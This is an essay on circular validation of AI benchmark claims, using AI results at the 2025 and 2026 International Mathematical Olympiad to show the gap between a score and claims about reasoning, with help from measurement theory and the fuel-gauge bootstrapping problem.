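# When a benchmark score is both the measurement and the claim: circularity in validating AI evaluations

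## What a benchmark score is and how it supports a claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Running an artificial intelligence (AI) system on the tasks produces a score, which people use to measure the system and compare it with others. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. People usually quote a score to support a claim about what the system can do. That claim may only restate the score, or it may be as broad as "this system reasons like an expert".

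Validation means checking whether a score supports the claim based on it. It becomes circular when the evidence for trusting the score already depends on the score being right. For instance, a developer might argue that a test measures reasoning because a system that reasons well scored high on it, when the high score is the only reason to think the system reasons well. In a milder case, the claim merely restates the score, so the evidence fits the claim perfectly but nobody learns anything beyond the score.

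A real score makes the difference easier to see. In July 2025 Google quoted the president of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students, as confirming that a Google DeepMind system had earned 35 of a possible 42 points, as the newspaper Dawn (2025) reported. Here are three sentences that someone could write about it:

1. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 IMO.
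2. The system can accurately answer linear algebra questions from a textbook.
3. The system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert.

All these claims rest on the same 35 points. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) open *Measurement to Meaning* with the linear algebra claim and the reasoning claim. They consider the step to linear algebra reasonable and the step to reasoning much larger. Human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and an IMO score gives little information about any of these. Their Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, describes such overgeneralisation as common.

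### Instruments, measurements and claims

A measurement instrument is the tool that produces the score. In the DeepMind case, it was the six problems of the 2025 IMO and the marking scheme. A measurement is the score a system gets on the instrument under stated conditions, here 35 out of 42 points. The conditions are part of the measurement because the same system might well score differently with twice the time, or with ten attempts from which a person picked the best.

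Evaluation is the broader task of interpreting measurements in context. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that answers 15 of 20 IMO questions correctly. Its 75% accuracy is a measurement, and concluding from it that the system is proficient in competition-level algebra is an evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies on how to evaluate AI, found the word used more loosely, for anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of systemic risk.

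A claim is an assertion, judgement or decision about the system, and its object is the property it attributes to the system. That property may be a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook. Or it may be a construct, an abstract property that they can measure only through indicators. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, and its indicators include problem sets and expert judgements that evaluators hope reflect it.

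The notion of a construct comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. An investigator who reports only this correlation and the conditions of the study has made no interpretation. If he then claims that test X measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become relevant. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat at the thought of failing. The data are the same, but his claim is now about a construct rather than a criterion, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

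Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) separate four levels in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*: the background concept (the loose everyday idea), the systematized concept (an explicit definition of it), the instrument, and the individual measurements. In their view, machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept to the instrument, skipping the explicit definition. Using marks from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) to measure "mathematical reasoning" shows why that definition is needed. The IMO's stated aims are to find and encourage gifted young mathematicians, build friendships between countries, exchange information on school syllabuses and promote mathematics. Its organisers did not set out to measure reasoning in the abstract, so anyone who uses the marks that way has to supply the definition.

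### The IMO as an instrument

More than 100 countries send teams to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each with up to six contestants who are under 20 and not yet in higher education, according to the IMO's *What is IMO?*. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours, under the IMO's *Regulations*. They write out proofs and may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. The participating countries propose new problems, and a Jury made up of the team leaders picks six from a confidential shortlist.

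Each problem is marked in whole numbers from 0 to 7, which gives the maximum of 42. A team's leaders and a separate group of coordinators first mark each script independently, using a scheme that the Jury has approved, and then meet to agree on the mark. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. An IMO score is therefore a sum of human judgements about written arguments, with credit for partial progress, unlike the "15 of 20 correct" in the example above, which counts correct answers. A system that finds correct answers through flawed arguments could do well on such a count and still get a low IMO score.

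The Jury may give medals to about half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, and it sets new cutoffs each year from that year's results. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes a procedure, dating from 2015, in which Jury members vote on charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing the scores behind them. In 2025 the gold cutoff was 35, exactly the score of the AI systems covered in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. In 2026 the cutoffs were 29 for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One British contestant won gold in 2026 with four complete solutions and a single mark on the sixth problem, a total of 29 that would have missed gold a year earlier.

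"Gold-medal level" is a different claim from "35 out of 42". The score is the number of marks the coordinators gave, while the medal depends on how that score ranks among those of several hundred teenagers who faced the same problems. By Myers's figures, 72 of 630 contestants won gold in 2025 and 55 of 666 in 2026. Comparing one AI system's gold from one year with another's from the next means comparing ranks among different contestants on different problems.

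### What it means to validate a score

Whether the IMO is a valid test for AI systems is the sort of question Cronbach and Meehl considered naive. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," they wrote, and a test may support some of the inferences people draw from it but not others. Validity, in this sense, is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score. The three sentences about the DeepMind result therefore have to be judged separately. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an IMO score that is a poor measure of general reasoning may still be good evidence for something narrower, so discarding it altogether would be a waste.

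Each kind of validity concerns a different way an interpretation of a score can fail. Content validity is whether the test items cover what the claim is about. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings, such as when the problems come in another format. Criterion validity is whether the score agrees with, or predicts, a separate accepted standard. Psychologists call this concurrent validity if the score and the standard are measured at about the same time, and predictive validity if the standard is measured later.

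Construct validity is whether a score reflects the abstract property that people take it to measure. Evidence for it comes in several forms. Structural validity is whether the test has the same structure as the construct, so that a test of reasoning contains the component skills of reasoning. Convergent validity is whether the score rises and falls with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is whether it does not track measures of something else, such as memorisation. Cronbach and Meehl's test X shows how convergent and discriminant evidence work together. In their imagined follow-up studies, X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. Both sets of results support the interpretation that X measures anxiety, and the weak correlations make it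 hard to maintain that X measures ambition.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a score. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a focus on IMO problems might lead developers to neglect other reasoning skills. They also note that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If the benchmarks do not capture that risk, the classification is falsely reassuring.

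### From the score to the claim

Which kinds of validity matter most depends on how far the object of the claim is from what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish four relations between measurement and claim. The claim may be about the same criterion the evaluator measured, about a different criterion with direct support from the score, about a different criterion with support only through a construct, or about a construct itself.

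| Relation between measurement and claim | Example, starting from IMO accuracy | Validity in question |
|---|---|---|
| Same criterion (the identity case) | The system solves IMO problems accurately | Content; external, if the claim is about another setting |
| Different criterion, direct link | The system solves textbook linear algebra, because IMO accuracy predicts it | Content, external and above all criterion |
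| Different criterion, link through a construct | IMO accuracy shows mathematical reasoning, which in turn produces accurate linear algebra | Content, external and construct |
| Construct | The system has mathematical reasoning | All of these, and above all construct |

Later in the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues divide the middle of this range differently, by whether the two criteria are signs of the same construct or of two related ones. Accuracy at the IMO and in linear algebra would both be signs of mathematical reasoning. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and medical diagnosis involve two related constructs, scientific reasoning and medical reasoning. This division does not quite match the earlier one, because a score can directly predict a result that depends on different abilities. For someone checking a claim, it is more useful to ask whether the link is direct or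 mediated, since the answer determines what evidence to look for.

In the identity case, criterion and construct validity need no separate argument, because the evaluator has measured what the claim is about. It is debatable whether a claim so close to its evidence is circular, but either way the claim can be broader than it looks. "The system scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems" describes a past event, while "The system solves IMO problems accurately" also covers next year's papers, and six problems are a small sample for that broader claim. If the writer means the product that customers use, and the developer tested something else, external validity is also in question.

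The linear algebra claim has less support than Salaudeen and colleagues suggest. They call it reasonable because IMO problems often involve advanced undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. But the IMO's rules call for countries to submit problems from pre-university mathematics. Some contestants use linear algebra in their solutions, but the rules don't require the exam to cover what a linear algebra textbook covers. The overlap in content is therefore not enough to support the claim on its own. An evaluator could look for further support by giving both tests to many systems and checking whether those with high IMO marks also do well on the textbook questions.

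Theorists disagree about whether anyone with such data also needs to know what ability the IMO measures. Messick, a major figure in educational testing, held that every kind of validity is part of construct validity. Lissitz and Samuelsen objected in 2007 that this undervalues practical usefulness, and Salaudeen and colleagues agree with them. In their view, if IMO accuracy reliably predicts linear algebra accuracy, it is valid for that purpose even while people argue over the ability behind it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example of the same idea, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

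They also saw the limit of this approach. A counsellor has to forecast how a person will behave in situations for which nobody has a correlation, so he relies on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. Buyers of AI systems are mostly in the same position. They want to know how a system will do a job on which no one has tested it, so they reason through a construct, whether or not they say so. To do this well, they would need what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, an explicit account of how constructs relate to one another and to what can be observed. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI lacks such a network.

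Even a perfect score of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would not by itself show that an AI system reasons as well as human experts, because the contestants are school students. Suppose an evaluator then compares the system with experts, and a system that scored 35 at the IMO does badly on another test of mathematical reasoning. The IMO may not measure reasoning, the theory linking the two tests may be wrong, or the second experiment may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl called the choice between such explanations a gamble about where to direct one's effort. A psychologist who studies anxiety can use decades of earlier findings to weigh the odds, but there is much less evidence about "reasoning" in AI systems.

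## Whether claiming exactly what was measured is circular

An evaluator can avoid that gamble by claiming nothing beyond the score. Written out as an argument, this identity case has one premise and one conclusion:

- Premise: The DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 IMO.
- Conclusion: The DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 IMO.

Logicians would call this argument valid, since its premise cannot be true while its conclusion is false. (This sense of "valid" is separate from the validity of a test score.) But nobody could learn anything from it, because its premise and conclusion are the same sentence, and anyone who doubts one also doubts the other.

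The evidence for that sentence comes from outside the argument. Coordinators read the system's proofs and awarded marks, and Google reported the total. If Google had reported the wrong total, both lines would be false and the argument would still be valid. So the claim can be false, and it can inform someone who missed the announcement, but it cannot be evidence for itself.

### Repetition, free validity and circular validation

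People who call such a claim circular may be making any of three complaints. The mildest is that the claim repeats the result. It does, but that is no more a fault than reporting the temperature a thermometer shows.

Another complaint is that the claim is automatically valid. Salaudeen and colleagues agree and see no harm in it. They consider construct and criterion validity "trivially satisfied" when the claim is about a system's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions and the evaluator has measured that accuracy with GPQA. They suggest that someone may already have done the hard work of turning a loose idea into a set of questions. They still want evidence on content, because GPQA may leave out relevant topics. Their identity case is also slightly wider than the two lines above, because it infers "new GPQA accuracy" from GPQA accuracy, which is a small prediction.

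Cronbach and Meehl described the situation differently. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluations, quotes their line that construct validation is involved when someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that is not "operationally defined". On their account, the question of construct validity doesn't arise for a claim about the score itself. This seems better than calling construct validity "satisfied", which suggests that somebody ran a check and the test passed. Salaudeen and colleagues grade claims about GPQA on a report card with a column for construct validity. If a claim about the score alone got a good grade there, a reader could mistake the grade for a finding about GPQA, when it would only reflect how narrowly someone had worded the claim.

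The serious complaint is circular validation, in which someone uses a score to vouch for the test that produced it. It takes two sentences:

1. This benchmark measures reasoning, because systems that reason well get high scores on it.
2. These systems reason well, because they get high scores on this benchmark.

Both sentences are normal things to say. Test-makers often defend a test in the first way, by comparing groups whose ability they already know. Salaudeen and colleagues count it in GPQA's favour that experts do better on it than non-experts. This comparison is real evidence because the experts are considered experts on the basis of their training, not their GPQA scores. People say the second sentence when they use a test that somebody has already validated. The argument becomes circular when each sentence has only the other to support it.

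### Vogel's fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example of this fault in 2000 as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In his example, a driver called Roxanne has a working fuel gauge but no reason to think that it works or that it doesn't. She sets out to check the gauge by reading it. In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen breaks her reasoning into five steps, each of which has a counterpart in benchmark validation.

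| Step | Roxanne and her gauge | An evaluator and a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The gauge reads "full" | Model A gets a high score |
| (b) | The tank is full | Model A reasons well |
| (c) | So the reading matches the tank | So the score matches the model's reasoning |
| (d) | On many occasions, the reading has matched the tank | For many models, the score has matched the reasoning |
| (e) | The gauge is reliable | The benchmark measures reasoning |

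Briesen locates the circularity in step (b). Roxanne cannot see into the tank, so her only reason to believe it is full is the gauge's reading, and that reason is good only if (e) is true. The evaluator is in the same position if the score is their only information about how well Model A reasons.

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) describes a gauge that reads "full" on the first day and a quarter on the second. After ten days, Roxanne credits it with a flawless record, which it would have had whatever the needle showed. Low benchmark scores likewise seem as accurate as high ones, because the evaluator calls a model with a low score a poor reasoner. Roxanne's check would pass a gauge stuck on "full", just as the evaluator's would pass a benchmark with a scrambled answer key.

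Testing more models does not remove the circularity. In Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, Roxanne knows in advance that her gauge is either always right or always wrong, so she needs only one reading to "prove" that it is always right. The fault therefore cannot lie in a small sample. Titelbaum blames what he calls a no-lose investigation, in which the investigator starts with no justification for a conclusion but knows that nothing she finds will count against it and that, if it is true, she will end up with justification for it. In his example, a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has them and convincing inventions if he hasn't. The stories turn out to be true, but the king has still learned nothing about the jester's love life.

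Philosophers agree that Roxanne has gone wrong but disagree about where. Barnett defends a qualified version of the view that she goes wrong on the first day, by trusting a gauge whose reliability is an open question. Others think she may trust the gauge about the fuel but may not use those readings to assess the gauge. Briesen reports a proposal by Jonathan Weisberg that her mistake is the last step, where she generalises from a track record.

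If Barnett is right, people must give up the claim that "Model A reasons well" along with the claim that "the benchmark measures reasoning", because they were never entitled to the claim about Model A. If his opponents are right, people may go on calling models good reasoners because of their scores, as long as they stop citing those models as evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning. Barnett's view seems to suit new benchmarks better. Most drivers trust a fuel gauge because they have filled the tank and watched the needle rise, but people have little comparable experience with a new test of reasoning.

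Roxanne could escape the circle by checking her fuel gauge against a dipstick. For a mathematics benchmark, an equivalent check might be to have mathematicians read the models' proofs on other problems without knowing the benchmark scores. Titelbaum complains that philosophers have said very little about how independent such a check has to be. He also doubts that this sort of circularity is always a fault, since people rely partly on past perception when they trust their eyes. But while nobody can check perception as a whole without relying on perception, mathematicians can judge a proof without consulting a benchmark.

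Barnett distinguishes Roxanne's procedure from a more direct one, in which a visitor to an island asks a stranger whether he is one of the islanders who always answer correctly. The stranger says yes, and the visitor believes him, although an islander who always answers incorrectly would also have said yes. Asking a language model whether its own answers are right is similar.

A validation can also be partly circular. Suppose someone ranks models by their average score on four benchmarks, then defends one of the four by showing that it correlates with the average. Even if scores on the four were uncorrelated and had equal variance, each benchmark would have a correlation of 0.50 with the average, because it makes up a quarter of that average. With *k* such benchmarks, the correlation is 1/√*k*, which is still about 0.32 for ten. The evaluator can remove this effect by leaving the benchmark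 out of the average before comparing the two.

### When "IMO ability" becomes "mathematical ability"

A different faulty argument resembles the identity case and depends on a change of meaning:

1. The system scored 35 out of 42, so it has high IMO ability.
2. High IMO ability is high mathematical ability.
3. So the system has high mathematical ability.

In line 1, "IMO ability" means the score, so the line needs no further evidence. Line 2 is plausible only if "IMO ability" means something more, such as whatever makes a person good at these problems. But with that meaning, line 1 needs evidence, because a system might get the score in some other way. A reader who doesn't notice the change in meaning will treat the broader claim as if it were as certain as the claim about the score.

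Americans made this mistake after the First World War. Army psychologists had tested recruits and found an average "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring put much of the blame on the vocabulary. Psychologists had called tested intelligence "mental age" and its increase "mental growth", as if the tests covered the whole mind, even though some competent army surgeons had scored low. He wrote that the skill and knowledge the tests did not measure presumably keep growing throughout adult life.

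*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes the same step in AI as an assumption of transferability, meaning that benchmark performance is taken to justify conclusions about the broader capability. It argues that without this assumption, people would see where the benchmark falls short of the capability and could address the gap. Vague definitions help to hide the gap, because a change in the meaning of "reasoning" is hard to catch if nobody has written down what the word means. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the concept or none at all.

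A writer can announce that "mathematical ability" will mean the IMO score. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that it makes little sense to call such a definition right or wrong, and that one should ask how satisfactory it is. He wanted it to resemble the ordinary concept, though not exactly. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, illustrates the point with a definition of intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and easy to apply, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know about intelligence. Defining mathematical ability as the IMO score is far less absurd, but most readers will forget the definition and assume the ordinary meaning.

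### Letting the test define the concept

Boring himself proposed keeping the narrow meaning and saying so. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote, and he meant this as a starting point until observation allowed psychologists to extend the definition. They could extend it by comparing people's test scores with their performance at other things, which would give them evidence from outside the test. He read a correlation of 60% as showing that an ability was 60% intelligence and 40% something else. A modern statistician would square the figure and say that the two measures share 36% of their variance.

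The physicist Percy Bridgman took a more radical view in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), writing that "the concept is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". Length, for example, is what one finds by laying a measuring rod along an object in a specified way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman reached pressures in his laboratory nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and all the existing gauges broke down. This gave him good reason to wonder what a concept means where nobody can measure it.

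Bridgman took the lesson from Einstein. Physicists had long spoken of distant events happening at the same time without saying what anyone would have to do to find out. He thought that if they had tied their concepts to operations from the start, they would not have had to revise those concepts because of relativity. The identity case is secure in the same way, because "35 out of 42" will remain true whatever researchers later discover about how language models reason.

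The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it is. An operationalist can therefore say that the IMO measures IMO ability, but cannot count this in the IMO's favour, because a worthless test would measure its own concept just as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman later admitted that equating meanings with operations went too far when taken out of context.

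Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom revived Boring's slogan in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014). Scores on all kinds of intelligence test correlate positively, and the classical explanation is a common cause, general intelligence or *g*. In their alternative, called mutualism, abilities such as memory, spatial ability and language help one another develop, so the scores correlate although no single ability causes them to. If mutualism is correct, an IQ score is an index, like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, that summarises its parts without causing them. Psychologists who choose different subtests get a different index, and the best index is the one that best predicts success in education, work or society.

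An IMO total is easy to treat as an index, since it is the sum of six marks. But an index can't explain the marks it is calculated from, so we could no longer say that the system solved five problems because it has high IMO ability. That would be like explaining a rise in share prices by a rise in the Dow, which is calculated from those prices.

None of these defences helps the evaluator whose argument is circular. Bridgman's definition gives no reason to prefer one test over another, Boring appeals to performance outside the test, and van der Maas and colleagues appeal to prediction. These defences let the test define the word, but they still need evidence from outside the test to show that the score is worth having.

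Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a much stricter condition in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. This condition cannot apply when the claim is only the score itself, because a score does not cause itself. Salaudeen and colleagues consider construct validity trivially satisfied in this case, but Borsboom and colleagues would presumably reply that nobody has yet named an attribute for the test to measure.

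Borsboom's name is on both papers, and they are compatible. The later one questions whether we should speak of "intelligence measurement" at all if the scores have no common cause. Boring's slogan is for people who want to keep using that term anyway.

The causal condition is especially hard to meet for language models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that defenders of this condition would have to demonstrate a mechanism linking a capability to the scores. They might look for it in the model's internal components, or they might conclude that benchmarks do not measure capabilities and reserve the word for humans. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets a weaker requirement. If scores on several mathematics benchmarks rise and fall together, and do so in a pattern distinct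 from tests of other things, there is better reason to believe that the benchmarks estimate a shared capability. This is reasonable evidence, but scores can also correlate without a common cause, as in mutualism. The evidence also has to come from several benchmarks rather than a single score.

### Whether each IMO paper defines its own concept

Bridgman accepted that two sets of operations give two concepts, which strictly should have two names. The 2025 and 2026 IMO papers had different problems and marking schemes, so on a strict reading they define two concepts, "IMO-2025 ability" and "IMO-2026 ability". Nobody could then say that AI systems got better at the IMO between the two years, because the two scores would measure different abilities. Even one paper might yield several concepts, because a developer performs a different operation by allowing more time or by changing the harness,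 the software that prompts the model, runs repeated attempts and selects the answer.

The philosopher Carl Hempel considered this result intolerable. He argued that concepts of length and temperature would multiply without end, and science would lose sight of one of its main aims, a simple and unified account of what people observe. In AI evaluation, people use benchmarks to compare systems and follow progress, and they could do neither if every revision of a test defined a new concept.

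Operationalists can reply that Hempel assumes the two tests measure the same thing when he should have to show it. They may well do so, but sharing a name is no evidence of it. Bridgman let physicists keep one name for two operations if the results agreed wherever they could carry out both. Surveyors, for example, measure short distances with a tape and long ones by sighting along beams of light. Bridgman thought they could keep calling both "length" because nobody had detected a numerical difference between the results.

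An evaluator could look for the same kind of agreement by giving both IMO papers to the same systems under identical conditions. If the systems came out in much the same order on both papers, and a stable rule converted one year's marks into the other's, it would be reasonable to speak of one IMO ability, even if the raw marks differed because one paper was harder. The systems must not have trained on published solutions to either paper. Because each year's paper has only six problems, the evaluator would also need many systems, or many years of papers, to learn much from the order.

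This reply answers Hempel's complaint about endless concepts, but it also opens the operationalist's claims to error. Once "IMO ability" covers two exam papers, someone who attributes it to a system based on only one of them can be wrong. The claim is no longer identical to the measurement, so it needs evidence like any other. An operationalist can have a concept that is safe from error or one that is useful for comparing years, but it is hard to see how the same concept could be both. Most people who quote IMO results want one that is useful for comparing years.

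### When the identity case is harmless and when it is circular

An identity claim is harmless if it covers only the problems, marking and conditions of the measurement, and if people have a reason to trust the marks other than that they are high. Human contestants' marks at the IMO meet the second requirement because two sets of markers assess each script separately, which would be just as good a reason to trust a score of 5. Giving the result a name such as "IMO ability" is also harmless, as long as the name still means only the score.

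The claim becomes circular when someone uses it to answer a doubt about its own basis. Suppose a critic thinks the markers were too generous to an AI system. The developer can answer this properly by having the proofs marked again by people who don't know the first result. But if the developer replies that such a strong system would hardly have made the mistakes the critic describes, and knows the system is strong only from the disputed marks, the reply is circular in the same way as Roxanne's reasoning.

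The same thing can happen without any one person arguing in a circle. A developer reports a high score, and journalists call the model a leading reasoner because of it. The benchmark's makers then write that their test must be good, since the leading reasoners get the highest scores. The developer's original claim was harmless, and would have remained so if the benchmark's makers had checked why the journalists called the model "leading".

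## Writing out the claim and the measurement and comparing them

To check whether a claim is an identity claim, an evaluator can write the claim and the measurement side by side and compare them on six points: the system and its harness, the tasks, the conditions (time, tools, computing power and human help), the scoring, the comparison group and the date. If they differ on any point, the claim goes beyond the measurement and needs evidence to cover the difference.

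NVIDIA entered a system based on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) reports that the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff. Suppose a journalist sums this up as "Nemotron 3 Ultra solves IMO problems as well as a human gold medallist".

| Head | The journalist's claim | The measurement |
|---|---|---|
| System and harness | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Three versions of the model, in a harness that wrote hundreds of proofs per problem and submitted one |
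| Tasks | IMO problems | The six problems of 2026 |
| Conditions | (blank) | Two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, about 4,800 GPU-hours of computing |
| Marking | (blank) | Official IMO graders |
| Comparison group | Human gold medallists | The gold cutoff of 29, which the Jury set from the marks of 666 contestants |
| Date | (blank) | July 2026 |

Blanks in the claim are easy to overlook. A claim that leaves out the conditions is broader than one that states them, because it covers all conditions, including a user with one laptop and ten minutes. The journalist can fill a blank by copying the matching entry from the measurement, though this makes the sentence longer and less exciting.

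The entries for the system differ the most. One of the three versions is the model that NVIDIA offers to everyone, and the company trained the other two further on mathematical proofs. For each problem, the three versions together wrote 384 first attempts. The two specialised versions marked every attempt, and the harness sent the best ones back for revision, for up to eight rounds. A final round of marking picked the proof to submit. NVIDIA has published the specialised versions and the code, so anyone with enough chips can run the same system, but somebody who types a problem into the ordinary model is using a different system.

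### How changed conditions alter a result

Some differences hardly matter, so an evaluator also has to ask whether the score would probably have changed. The mathematician Terence Tao, himself an IMO gold medallist, gave the best-known answer for the IMO in July 2025, in remarks that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints. He imagined a team leader who bends the rules for six human contestants. The leader might:

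- give them several days per problem, or put them in a machine that makes months pass for them during the exam;
- rewrite the problems in a format they find easier;
- let them use textbooks, algebra software or the internet;
- have all six work on the same problem and share their progress;
- steer them towards promising approaches;
- collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best;
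- withdraw the team without telling anyone if no solution is good enough.

The students still write every solution, but Tao thought that students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of the altered ones. He advised against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI systems and contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams had chosen the test method.

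Two of his changes apply to Nemotron. The harness submitted the best of many attempts, and the chips worked in parallel, which had much the same effect as his time machine, since one chip would have needed 200 days to do the same 4,800 GPU-hours of work. Others don't apply, because the system had no tools or internet access and was given the organisers' own problem statements.

Moshkov and colleagues also let the system run past the deadline, and the result shows how a score can depend on the test conditions. After searching for nearly eight and a half hours, the system found a new proof for Problem 6, where its submitted proof had earned one point. A panel of independent mathematicians gave the new proof 4 out of 7, which would bring the total to 33. But the panel did not have the official marking scheme, so both the time and the marking differed from those used for the official 30. Moshkov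 and colleagues rightly say that the 4 is not an official IMO result.

Tao's last change has no row in the table, because it affects which results the public hears about. If ten companies enter and only the three with good scores announce them, the announced scores may all be correct but still give too favorable an impression of the ten. The IMO publishes contestants' marks even when they are zero. In 2025, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* complained that no formal rules governed the AI companies' participation.

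*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's points but treats them as minor. It argues that almost any high-school student given all these advantages, except proof software, internet searches and very strong hints, would still score close to zero. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that AI can solve IMO problems at all, but a weaker defence of "as well as a gold medallist", because that claim compares a system with people who worked under fixed rules. Nemotron cleared the cutoff by one point, so a small change in the rules could have decided whether that comparison held.

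### AI results in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions for the company. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that experts had first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and that the systems had then run for two to three days. "Silver-medal level" accurately described the score, but human silver medallists had far less time and no experts to translate the problems into a formal language.

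At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 by solving the same five problems in ordinary mathematical language and within the contestants' time limit. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, but OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each proof independently and then agree on the score.

Some of the people who mark the IMO objected even to the word "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader's account of that year's competition, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators is not the same as going through the IMO's approved channels. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators for verdicts on the spot. Coordinators usually consult one another to keep the marks consistent.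 The IMO's president confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points, but *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, by the mathematician Emily Riehl in Scientific American, reports that he also said the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including the computing power and any human help. Readers had to take the companies' word for those conditions.

Any competent marker would give 7 to a clean and complete proof, and readers who went through some of the 2025 solutions thought they were complete. The marking scheme matters more when a proof has a gap, because someone has to decide how many points to deduct. In a forum discussion between Myers and Buzzard (2025) a few weeks before the competition, Myers argued that AI and human scores are properly comparable only if the markers use the same scheme. Since the IMO keeps its schemes private, he thought developers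 should have asked the organisers to let coordinators mark their solutions.

*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that the models then on the market scored below 40% on the 2025 problems, or less than 17 points. So "AI's score at the 2025 IMO" could mean 35 points or less than half of that, depending on the system.

### AI results in 2026

Moshkov and colleagues report that Nemotron solved four of the problems completely (1, 2, 4 and 5) and scored one point on each of the other two. A human with a similar total could have a very different set of marks. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* page for the winning team lists one contestant with 32 points, including nothing on Problem 2 and full marks on Problem 6. He came 28th. Since 55 contestants won gold, Nemotron's score would have placed it between 29th and 55th out of 666.

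Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores. Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from the social media company RedNote, solved all six problems. Huawei announced the same result for its system, Celia. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* explains that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit within a time limit. RedNote said that it had prohibited human intervention and that its solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Huawei probably went through the same process, but the article quotes only RedNote about the marking. Until Huawei or the IMO confirms who marked Celia's solutions, a careful writer would report "a perfect score, according to Huawei". Readers can check NVIDIA's result more closely,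 because the company published the proofs it submitted.

Other groups took models that anyone could use, gave them the same six problems and arranged their own marking:

- Cline, which makes a coding tool, tested eight models. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the company reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, scored 30 when markers graded the proofs blind.
- Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, tested five models. They gave 7 only for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. A different AI model audited each set of proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 42, while the Chinese model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 in its maker's harness and 32 in AutoFyn.
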